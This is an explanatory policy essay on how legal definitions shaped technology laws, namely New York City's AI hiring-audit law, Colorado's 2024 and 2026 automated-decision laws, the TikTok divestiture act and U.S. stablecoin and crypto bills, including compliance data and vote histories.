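The executive branch's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI would not affect the scope of a law that defined superintelligence, but it could affect a bill that left the word undefined. Judges usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning at the time of enactment, and a company could now cite the executive branch's usage as evidence of that meaning. The usage also makes a ban harder for sponsors to present, because voters who have learned the administration's term could reasonably think a "superintelligence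 ban" would ban the chatbots on their phones.

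## Automated-decision laws in New York City and Colorado

None of the bills to ban superintelligence has passed, so nobody has had to apply their definitions. New York City and Colorado have enacted laws on more ordinary software that scores job applicants, borrowers or tenants. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 has been in force since July 2023, long enough for researchers and state auditors to check who complies. Colorado's SB 24-205 of 2024 had a much broader definition, and legislators replaced the law before it took effect.

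Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for bias by race and sex, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

Like the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, the New York City statute quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* refers to "any computational process" derived from AI or data analytics that issues "simplified output", such as a score. The city's definition is narrower because the output must also bear on employment decisions, and the employer must use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

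"Assist" could still cover a lot. In ordinary English, a score that helps a recruiter sort a thousand résumés substantially assists the recruiter, even if the recruiter makes every choice. In September 2022 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, proposed a stricter meaning. Ray and Paretti (2022), in *New York City Proposes Regulations*, told employers that the proposal would "define and limit the scope" of the phrase. The final rule of April 2023, summarized by National Law Review, applies the law only if an employer does one of three things:

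- relies solely on the software's output, with no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that this was narrower than the statute (CDT (2022)). The research institute Data & Society agreed, pointing out in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that employers typically don't use these tools for final decisions, so a rule about tools that replace or dominate human judgment wouldn't cover much of their use.

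The narrow test can't have helped the bill pass, because the city council had already voted for the looser phrase in 2021. The sequence is closer to deliberate ambiguity, in which legislators leave a phrase vague and an agency later decides what it means. There is no direct evidence that council members planned this, though. The phrase also did not satisfy everyone who wanted regulation. Two days after the vote, the Center for Democracy & Technology called the bill "deeply flawed".

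### How an employer can fall outside the law

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in its hiring decisions, an interview 35 percent and references 25 percent. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other single factor. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law probably no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

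The score can still decide who gets the job. Under the new weights, a candidate with 80 for the interview, 80 for references and 40 from the software gets a total of

0.40 × 80 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.35 × 40 = 66.

A rival with scores of 70, 70 and 90 gets 77 overall and wins, even though the people involved preferred the first candidate. The first candidate's lawyer could argue that the software had overruled human judgment, which would bring the employer back under the law. The employer would answer that nobody had reached a conclusion before adding up the scores.

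According to *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, employers that keep human managers in the predominant role "can properly note that they are not covered". Bills in the state legislature aimed to close this loophole and to let applicants sue both employers and the companies that make the tools.

The rule's wording is fairly precise, but applying it requires facts that only the employer has. The California Report later advised legislators to ask whether outsiders can check a threshold, and this one is very hard for them to check. An applicant can't see how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, and many recruiters have probably never written it down.

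### 391 employers, 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, looked for the audits and notices that the law requires. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell students acting as job seekers spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

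| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. If the law covered only 18 of the 391 employers, all of those it covered had published their audits, but if it covered 200, only 9 percent had. An employer that published no audit might not have used such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might have chosen not to publish an audit it had. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law or are exempt from it.

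Replies to the emails suggest that many employers thought they were exempt. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool did not meet the definition.

The 5 percent rate is not a good estimate for the whole city. The researchers drew most of their list from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs. They also added employers from a pilot search that had already found 14 with audits, which probably raised the rate. But the students never submitted applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

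Employers' discretion may also affect which audits the public sees. The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that level.

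The tools might be that fair, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Local Law 144 doesn't penalize a bad result, but publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a poor audit has good reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

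*Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. That would be broader than the city's rule and easier to check, since a vendor knows whether its product produces scores. But some employers would have to audit tools that barely affect their decisions.

### What later checks found

Public audits remained rare. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the audits they could find by early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

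In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

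So the narrow rule doesn't explain all the missing audits. If even half of those 17 cases were real violations, a good number of employers were covered by the law and ignored it. But narrow scope and weak enforcement make each other worse. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The city relied on complaints, and applicants can't complain about the use of AI if they don't know about it.

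The law may also have affected employers that never published an audit. Some stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A count of published audits leaves these employers out. It isn't clear that applicants benefited, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require audits of them.

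### Colorado's "substantial factor"

Colorado went much further than New York City. Its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning any that make, or are "a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision. These included decisions that significantly affected a person's access to, or terms for, education, employment, financial services, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

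Colorado's definition of "substantial factor" set a low bar. An AI system's output qualified if it assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". A score with only 5 percent of the weight meets that test, because it can decide between two applicants who are otherwise within five points of each other. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defined the term by that test alone. The final text also counted "any use" of AI to generate content, predictions or recommendations about a consumer that served as a basis for the decision.

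The bill also listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Without the list, a technology that was not a substantial factor would still not have been high-risk. The list therefore exempted nothing, though it may have reassured some readers.

Companies using a high-risk system would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management program, assess each system every year, notify consumers and offer appeals. These duties would have applied to banks, hospitals, landlords, schools and employers, a far larger group than the few developers that California's SB 53 covers.

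### From signing to repeal

The House passed the bill on May 8, 2024, only four weeks after sponsors introduced it on April 10, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Senate vote was 28 to 7 and the House vote 41 to 22, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Most of the opposition was Republican, but about half a dozen House Democrats also voted no.

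Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations", worried that it would stifle innovation. The Consumer Technology Association had urged him to reject it. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect. They had more than 20 months, as it was originally due to start on February 1, 2026.

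They used that time to challenge both the scope and the duties. In December 2024 the software industry group BSA sent legislators a marked-up copy of the law that tied "high-risk" to a system's intended purpose (BSA 2024). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies warned they would avoid doing business in Colorado because of the law's costs. Legislators postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026.

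Colorado replaced the law before then. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court while the Trump administration was pressing states to give up their AI laws, and on April 27, 2026, a judge temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which was based on a bipartisan committee's recommendations.

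### The old and new definitions

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) when a company uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The bill no longer uses the term "artificial intelligence" to set its scope.

| Part of the definition | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output for decisions about individuals |
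| Influence on the decision | Assists in making it and is capable of altering the outcome | Is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome |
| Fields | Eight, including housing and legal services | Seven, without legal services, and with housing limited to leasing or buying a home |
| Employment | Any "employment opportunity" | Only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship |
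| Spreadsheets | Exempt unless they are a substantial factor | Exempt if they need human analysis and don't use machine learning |
| Other exclusions | Narrow procedural tasks and some checks on past decisions | Also advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention, among others |
| People protected | Colorado residents | Also employees, and nonresidents whom a company evaluates for opportunities in Colorado |

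Law firms disagree about how much the new law reduces the scope of regulation. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) says it "substantially narrows" the regulation of these tools, while Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) says it "retains broad applicability". Both views have some support, because the new law has a stricter test of influence and a longer list of exclusions but defines the technology more broadly in one respect.

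A landlord's program might award 30 points for a steady job and 20 for good references, then reject anyone below 60. Because a person wrote every rule, the landlord could argue under the 2024 law that the program inferred nothing and was not AI. The 2026 law requires only computation on personal data, so it would cover the program. A company couldn't avoid the 2026 law by using an older method, as a bank might under the EU's AI Act.

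The next table applies Colorado's two definitions and New York City's rule to the same employer in cases that differ only in the software's role in hiring decisions.

| What the software does | New York City | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects applicants by itself | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Gives a score with 40 percent of the weight, more than any other factor | Covered | Covered | Covered |
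| Gives a score with 35 percent, when the interview has 40 | Probably not | Covered | Covered |
| Gives a score with 5 percent | Probably not | Covered | Unclear |
| Summarizes résumés without scoring them | Probably not | Arguably covered | Probably not |

### Who supported the replacement

Nine legislators sponsored Colorado's 2024 bill, and 45 of the state's 100 legislators sponsored its replacement, including Republican senators Mark Baisley and Barbara Kirkmeyer. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic Senate majority leader, was a lead sponsor of both. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him calling the first law "pretty aggressive" and reports broad bipartisan support for the second.

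The 2026 law cut companies' duties far more than it narrowed the scope, so the narrower definition may not be the main reason it passed. The law dropped the risk-management programs, the yearly assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Companies now mainly have to notify people that they use a covered tool, explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against someone, and let that person correct wrong data and ask for human review. The review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

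The broad 2024 definition still made the law harder to defend because it gave more kinds of businesses a reason to ask for changes. The delay before the law took effect gave them time to organize. But the replacement covers most of the same businesses and won much wider support, so breadth alone can't have caused the 2024 law's collapse.

### The fight over "non-de minimis"

The wider agreement of 2026 also depended on postponing the hard question of how much influence is more than trivial. The new law doesn't specify an amount, and it expressly lets the state attorney general clarify "materially influence" through examples, presumptions and objective indicators. A draft of the rules in August offered both a low and a high threshold for a "non-de minimis" factor, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Under a low threshold, the 5 percent score in the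 table would probably count.

By October, businesses and consumer groups were asking for opposite changes to the draft rules. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow a presumption of material influence to match the statute. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called for stronger rules.

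Rules that presume a hiring score influences the decision could fix part of what went wrong in New York City. An employer that disclosed nothing would then have to show that its score made no real difference. Without that presumption, outsiders would again have to guess how much a company relies on its software.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of an extra employee's time. At least at first, most companies in Colorado will therefore decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

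## Bills on TikTok and cryptocurrency

In two cases, Congress considered a pair of bills with similar aims but different definitions, which allows a closer test of whether a narrower, clearer definition wins votes. In 2023 a bill on a wide class of foreign technology stalled, but in 2024 Congress passed one that named TikTok. In 2025 Congress passed a law on one kind of cryptocurrency, but in 2026 a bill to classify nearly all kinds failed a vote in the Senate.

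### A TikTok bill without the word "TikTok"

The short-video app TikTok has more than 170 million American users. Chinese law requires its parent company, ByteDance, to cooperate with the government's intelligence work. Partly in response, Senators Mark Warner (D-Virginia) and John Thune (R-South Dakota) introduced the *RESTRICT Act* (2023) with 11 cosponsors from both parties. Truthout's *Restrict Act Critics Call the Far-Reaching TikTok Ban Bill a Patriot Act* pointed out that the word "TikTok" does not appear in the bill's 55 pages.

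The bill would have required the Commerce Department to block or limit risky "covered transactions". It defined a transaction as any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use of" an information or communications product, which included almost any hardware or software that handles data. A transaction was covered if a foreign adversary, or a company under its laws or control, had "any interest" in it. The bill listed six adversaries, including China and Russia, and let the secretary of commerce add more. Before acting, the secretary had to find an "undue or unacceptable risk", a term the bill did not define.

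A threshold of one million American users limited the president's power to force a sale, but the Commerce Department's power over transactions had no such minimum, so it could have acted against an app with 500 users.

Warner wanted this breadth because a general process would let the government deal with the next risky app without a new law, "so we aren't playing Whac-A-Mole", he said in The Dispatch's *The Debate Around a Bill to Ban TikTok, Explained*. Supporters of capability-based definitions of AI make much the same argument.

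The word "use" caused the most trouble. If Commerce banned TikTok, a student who opened it through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, would be using software in which a Chinese company has an interest. According to PolitiFact's *Would the RESTRICT Act criminalize the use of VPNs*, willful violations carried up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union thought prosecutors could apply those penalties to VPN users. The digital-rights group EFF agreed this was possible and asked Congress to rule it out.

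Warner and Thune replied that they meant to punish companies, not users. But their bill defined a "person" as "a natural person", meaning a human being, and its criminal penalties applied to "a person who willfully" broke the law. Read literally, the penalties covered the student but not ByteDance, probably because of a drafting mistake.

Some other fears had less basis. PolitiFact rejected the claim that merely having a VPN would be a crime. EFF, which opposed the bill, dismissed the idea that Commerce could investigate any website containing a foreign company's tracking code, but said the bill's broad language made such misreadings understandable. The free-speech group FIRE called the bill vague and overbroad, and the libertarian Cato Institute worried about its effects on speech, commerce and privacy.

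President Biden's national security adviser urged Congress to act quickly on the bill, MeriTalk reported, but the Senate never passed it, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead on January 3, 2025. Some critics thought the bill could send TikTok's users to prison. Others worried that it might leave TikTok alone. Washington Free Beacon's *White House-Backed TikTok Bill Is Toothless, China Hawks Say* reported complaints that it would let Commerce delay action until a long-running security review of TikTok ended. A bill that named the company could answer both objections.

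### Naming the company

Representatives Mike Gallagher (R-Wisconsin) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois) introduced such a bill, *H.R. 7521* (2024), on March 5, 2024. It prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating a "foreign adversary controlled application". An app could meet that definition in either of two ways:

- ByteDance, TikTok, or one of their subsidiaries or successors under foreign adversary control operates it.
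- A "covered company" under foreign adversary control operates it, and the president finds that the company presents a significant threat to national security.

A covered company runs an app or website where people create accounts and share content, and has had more than one million monthly users in at least two of the previous three months. A company counts as foreign-controlled if people or companies based in an adversary country hold a 20 percent stake in it. Before using the general test, the president must give public notice and send Congress a report describing the threat. The general test kept some of the flexibility Warner had wanted, but with more limits.

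The act also barred the attorney general from enforcing it against individual users. Companies faced fines of up to $5,000 for each user who accessed the app because of their violation. An app store that served all 170 million American users could therefore owe up to $850 billion.

The table compares the two bills in five invented or simplified cases.

| Case | RESTRICT Act | 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
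| TikTok | Covered if Commerce finds an undue risk | Covered by name |
| New Chinese video app with 3 million monthly users | Covered if Commerce finds an undue risk | Covered if the president finds a significant threat |
| Chinese weather app with 20 million users, unrelated to ByteDance, where nobody can post | Covered if Commerce finds an undue risk | Not covered |
| Video app with a 15 percent Chinese stake and no other Chinese control | Arguably covered, because of "any interest" | Not covered |
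| Student who opens a banned app through a VPN | Arguably covered | Not covered |

The general test was less carefully drafted than the naming clause. It excluded any company that operates a site mainly for product, business or travel reviews. Under a literal reading, a Chinese company with a popular video app could avoid the test by also running a small restaurant-review site. ByteDance could not use this exclusion because the act covered it by name.

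### From 352 votes to a foreign-aid package

The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 on March 13, eight days after its introduction, but it then slowed in the Senate. TikTok's lobbying prompted many calls to Congress but may have backfired with some legislators. Senator Thom Tillis, who supported the bill, reported one call to the police and told Fortune (2024) that the call showed the "enormous influence" of social media on young people.

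House leaders put a revised version in a larger bill, the 21st Century Peace through Strength Act, which the House passed on April 20 (Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (HR 8038)*). The Senate passed that bill in a package with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, 79 to 18, on April 23, and Biden signed the package the next day.

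The House vote in March is much better evidence of support for the TikTok measure than the Senate vote in April. A senator who disliked the TikTok provisions would have had to vote against military aid to stop them. The Senate might have passed the measure as a separate bill, but possibly not so soon.

Several other differences could explain why this bill succeeded and the RESTRICT Act didn't. Members of Congress attended classified briefings on TikTok before they voted, though outsiders can't judge how persuasive these were. House leaders moved the bill quickly. The revised version gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American operations instead of 180, with a possible 90-day extension. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had asked for more time and backed the new version, so the longer deadline won an important supporter without changing the definition.

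Warner, who wrote the broad bill, also supported the narrow one, which at least suggests he thought it was worth having. The narrow bill's explicit protection for users also addressed the objection that had most united the RESTRICT Act's critics. But Warner and Thune could have added that protection to the RESTRICT Act without naming TikTok. The two bills are therefore good evidence that excluding ordinary people from a law's scope helps it pass, and weaker evidence that naming a company does.

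### How naming TikTok helped in court

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. Judges are usually suspicious of laws that single out one speaker, because the government may be punishing that speaker's views. But the Court found that TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the personal data it collects justified different treatment. It warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

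TikTok also argued that the exclusion for review sites favored some subjects of speech over others. The justices did not have to decide this, because the exclusion applied only to the general test and Congress had covered TikTok by name. If the law had reached TikTok only through the general test, the justices would have found this argument harder to avoid.

The challengers also objected that other apps could collect just as much data. The Court answered that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". Omitting those apps therefore did not make the law invalid, though such omissions can be evidence that the government's stated reason is not its real one.

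Naming a company in a law carries its own legal risk because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. A lower court rejected the claim that the TikTok law was a bill of attainder, reasoning that the law was meant to prevent future harm, and the Supreme Court later considered only free speech. Legislators who name a company need strong evidence about it, and in TikTok's case they had several years of investigations and failed negotiations.

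An AI bill could name today's leading developers, which would settle their status more clearly than any compute threshold. Congress would still need a general test, because the danger from an AI model depends mainly on what the model can do, and a list of companies would miss the next start-up to build a powerful one. TikTok was different because the danger lay in who controlled it, and a sale could remove that danger.

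A clear definition doesn't guarantee enforcement. Nobody disputed that the law applied to TikTok, which went offline for American users after the ruling but soon came back (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). On January 20, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

### A law for one kind of coin

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. The *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows only approved companies to issue "payment stablecoins" in the United States and requires them to hold at least a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins. A digital asset is a payment stablecoin if:

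- people use it, or its designers intend people to use it, for payment or settlement;
- its issuer must redeem it for a fixed amount of money; and
- its issuer promises a stable value, or creates a reasonable expectation of one.

An asset must meet all three conditions. The act excludes national currencies, bank deposits and, with an exception for approved issuers, securities such as stocks and bonds.

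| Digital asset | Payment stablecoin? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coin for payments that its issuer will always redeem for $1 | Yes | Meets all three conditions |
| Bitcoin | No | Has no issuer that must redeem it |
| Token redeemable for a gram of gold | No | Gold isn't a fixed amount of money |
| Coin that software tries to keep at $1, with no right to redeem it for money | No | Has no issuer that must redeem it for money |

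Leaving the coins in the last row unregulated is a serious omission if the aim is to protect buyers. TerraUSD, a coin of roughly that type, collapsed in 2022 and helped destroy about $40 billion in value. The act only orders the Treasury to study such coins. Hawley and Blumenthal's AI bill likewise ordered a study of superintelligence but didn't regulate it.

A company can tell in advance whether most of the definition applies to it, because it decides what its coin is for and whether to promise redemption. This makes the act's penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly issuing a coin without approval much easier to defend than the Sanders–Casar prison terms for building AI with certain abilities. A developer may discover those abilities only after training. People could still disagree somewhat about what counts as a "reasonable expectation", and the act requires the Treasury to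 write regulations that define terms.

Senators introduced the first version of the GENIUS Act on February 4, 2025. The Senate passed the final bill 68 to 30 on June 17, and the House passed it 308 to 122 on July 17, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *The GENIUS Act of 2025* (2025). Trump signed it the next day. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least 15 members of the Democratic caucus must have voted yes.

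The Senate had at first refused to take up the bill, by 48 votes to 49 on May 8. Senators revived it within two weeks, after negotiating changes that mostly concerned consumer protection, ethics and large technology companies. The bill's narrow definition had not been enough to win Democrats' support without those changes.

### Sorting every coin between two agencies

The CLARITY Act addressed the much larger question of which agency should regulate cryptocurrencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investments such as stocks, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees markets linked to commodities such as wheat and oil, but American law has never clearly assigned most cryptocurrencies to either. The act would have divided them between the two agencies and given most of the control to the CFTC, which is far smaller, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed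 crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

The House version defined a digital commodity roughly as an asset tied to a blockchain (a shared record of transactions) whose value comes, or is expected to come, from the use of that blockchain. For example, a token that buys $2 worth of file storage on a network might sell for $10 because buyers hope the company behind the network will attract more customers. One lawyer could argue that the token is a commodity because the whole $10 comes from present and expected use of the network, while another could argue that buyers are mostly betting on the company's work, as shareholders do.

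The answer determines which agency supervises a company and under which rules, so the company would care a great deal about it. Under the GENIUS Act, by contrast, the main question is whether one product needs approval.

The House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134 on July 17, 2025, the same day it passed the GENIUS Act. The two votes are useful to compare because the legislators, party leaders and political circumstances were the same. The CLARITY Act, the broader bill, got only 14 fewer votes, and even that gap might not be due to its definitions, since members could also have objected to its rules.

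The bill had much less support in the Senate. By September 2026 it was more than 600 pages long. On September 15 it got 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed to advance, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026)). The vote was on whether to end debate on a motion to take up the bill, not on final passage (EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026)).

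Part of the dispute was about definitions. Democrats argued that companies could escape SEC oversight by calling their shares tokens. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, replied that the bill "covers anything economically or functionally equivalent to a security" (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). Her wording might close the loophole, but only if regulators and courts agree on when a token is equivalent to a share.

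Better wording would not have resolved most of the other objections. Opponents thought the rules were too lenient and the CFTC too small to enforce them. Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt on Clarity Act Defeat and US Crypto Rules* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that a former White House crypto adviser blamed the bill's defeat on disputes over Trump's own holdings of digital assets. The vote also came seven weeks before the midterm elections, whereas the Senate passed the GENIUS Act in a year without midterms.

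Leadership and lobbying explain less. Trump supported both bills, and Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, called the CLARITY Act the "next logical step" after the GENIUS Act. Davis-Diver (2026) noted in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the crypto industry's unparalleled spending in the midterms could not buy the votes it needed.

Some Democrats may also have had reason to prefer the existing ambiguity. The SEC policed cryptocurrency aggressively under Biden and far less under Trump, as NPR notes, because the law left the agency so much choice. A senator who wanted strict enforcement could hope that the SEC would return to it under the next Democratic president, but a clear law that gave most of the market to the CFTC would remove that chance.

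The bill still had not passed the Senate by mid-November, and it will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Daodu thinks a revised Democratic bill in the next Congress is more likely than passage of this one.

### A broad "broker" in an infrastructure bill

In 2021 Congress passed a broad definition of "broker" that angered much of the cryptocurrency industry. Stockbrokers have to report their customers' sales to the tax authorities, and legislators wanted similar reports on cryptocurrency. That year's infrastructure bill therefore extended the term to anyone paid to regularly provide "any service effectuating transfers of digital assets on behalf of another person".

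An exchange such as Coinbase clearly fits this description. A validator, who earns fees by helping to confirm transactions on a blockchain, arguably fits it too. But a validator might confirm transfers without learning the name of anyone involved, and so could not file the reports. Software developers feared the definition might also cover them.

Several senators, including Lummis, negotiated an amendment to exempt validators and some makers of digital wallets. By then the Senate could add it only if no senator objected. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama objected after a colleague blocked Shelby's amendment on military spending. The Senate passed the bill 69 to 30 on August 10, with the broad definition intact. The House approved it in November, and Biden signed it.

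These votes show almost nothing about what legislators thought of the definition. The bill contained about $550 billion in new spending on roads, broadband and other projects. Congress's tax staff expected the cryptocurrency reports to bring in about $28 billion over ten years, roughly 5 percent of that spending. Few senators would have voted against the bill because of the word "broker". Narrowing the definition might also have reduced the expected revenue.

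The argument then moved to the Treasury, which told senators in 2022 that it did not plan to require reports from people without access to the necessary information. In mid-2024 it finished a rule for exchanges and other companies that hold customers' assets. In December it issued another for services that help people trade through software while keeping control of their assets. The industry objected to the December rule for much the same reason it had objected to the statute.

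Congress repealed that rule in 2025, by 70 votes to 28 in the Senate and 292 to 132 in the House, and Trump signed the repeal on April 10. The procedure Congress used bars the Treasury from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The repeal left the rule for exchanges and the 2021 definition in place. In July, Congress settled such questions in the statute itself when it passed the GENIUS Act, whose definition of a "digital asset service provider" expressly excludes validators and developers of certain software.

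The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was also a broad clause in a huge bill, but the budget process allowed a separate vote to remove it. Putting a disputed definition in a large bill protects it only if opponents can't get a vote on the definition alone.
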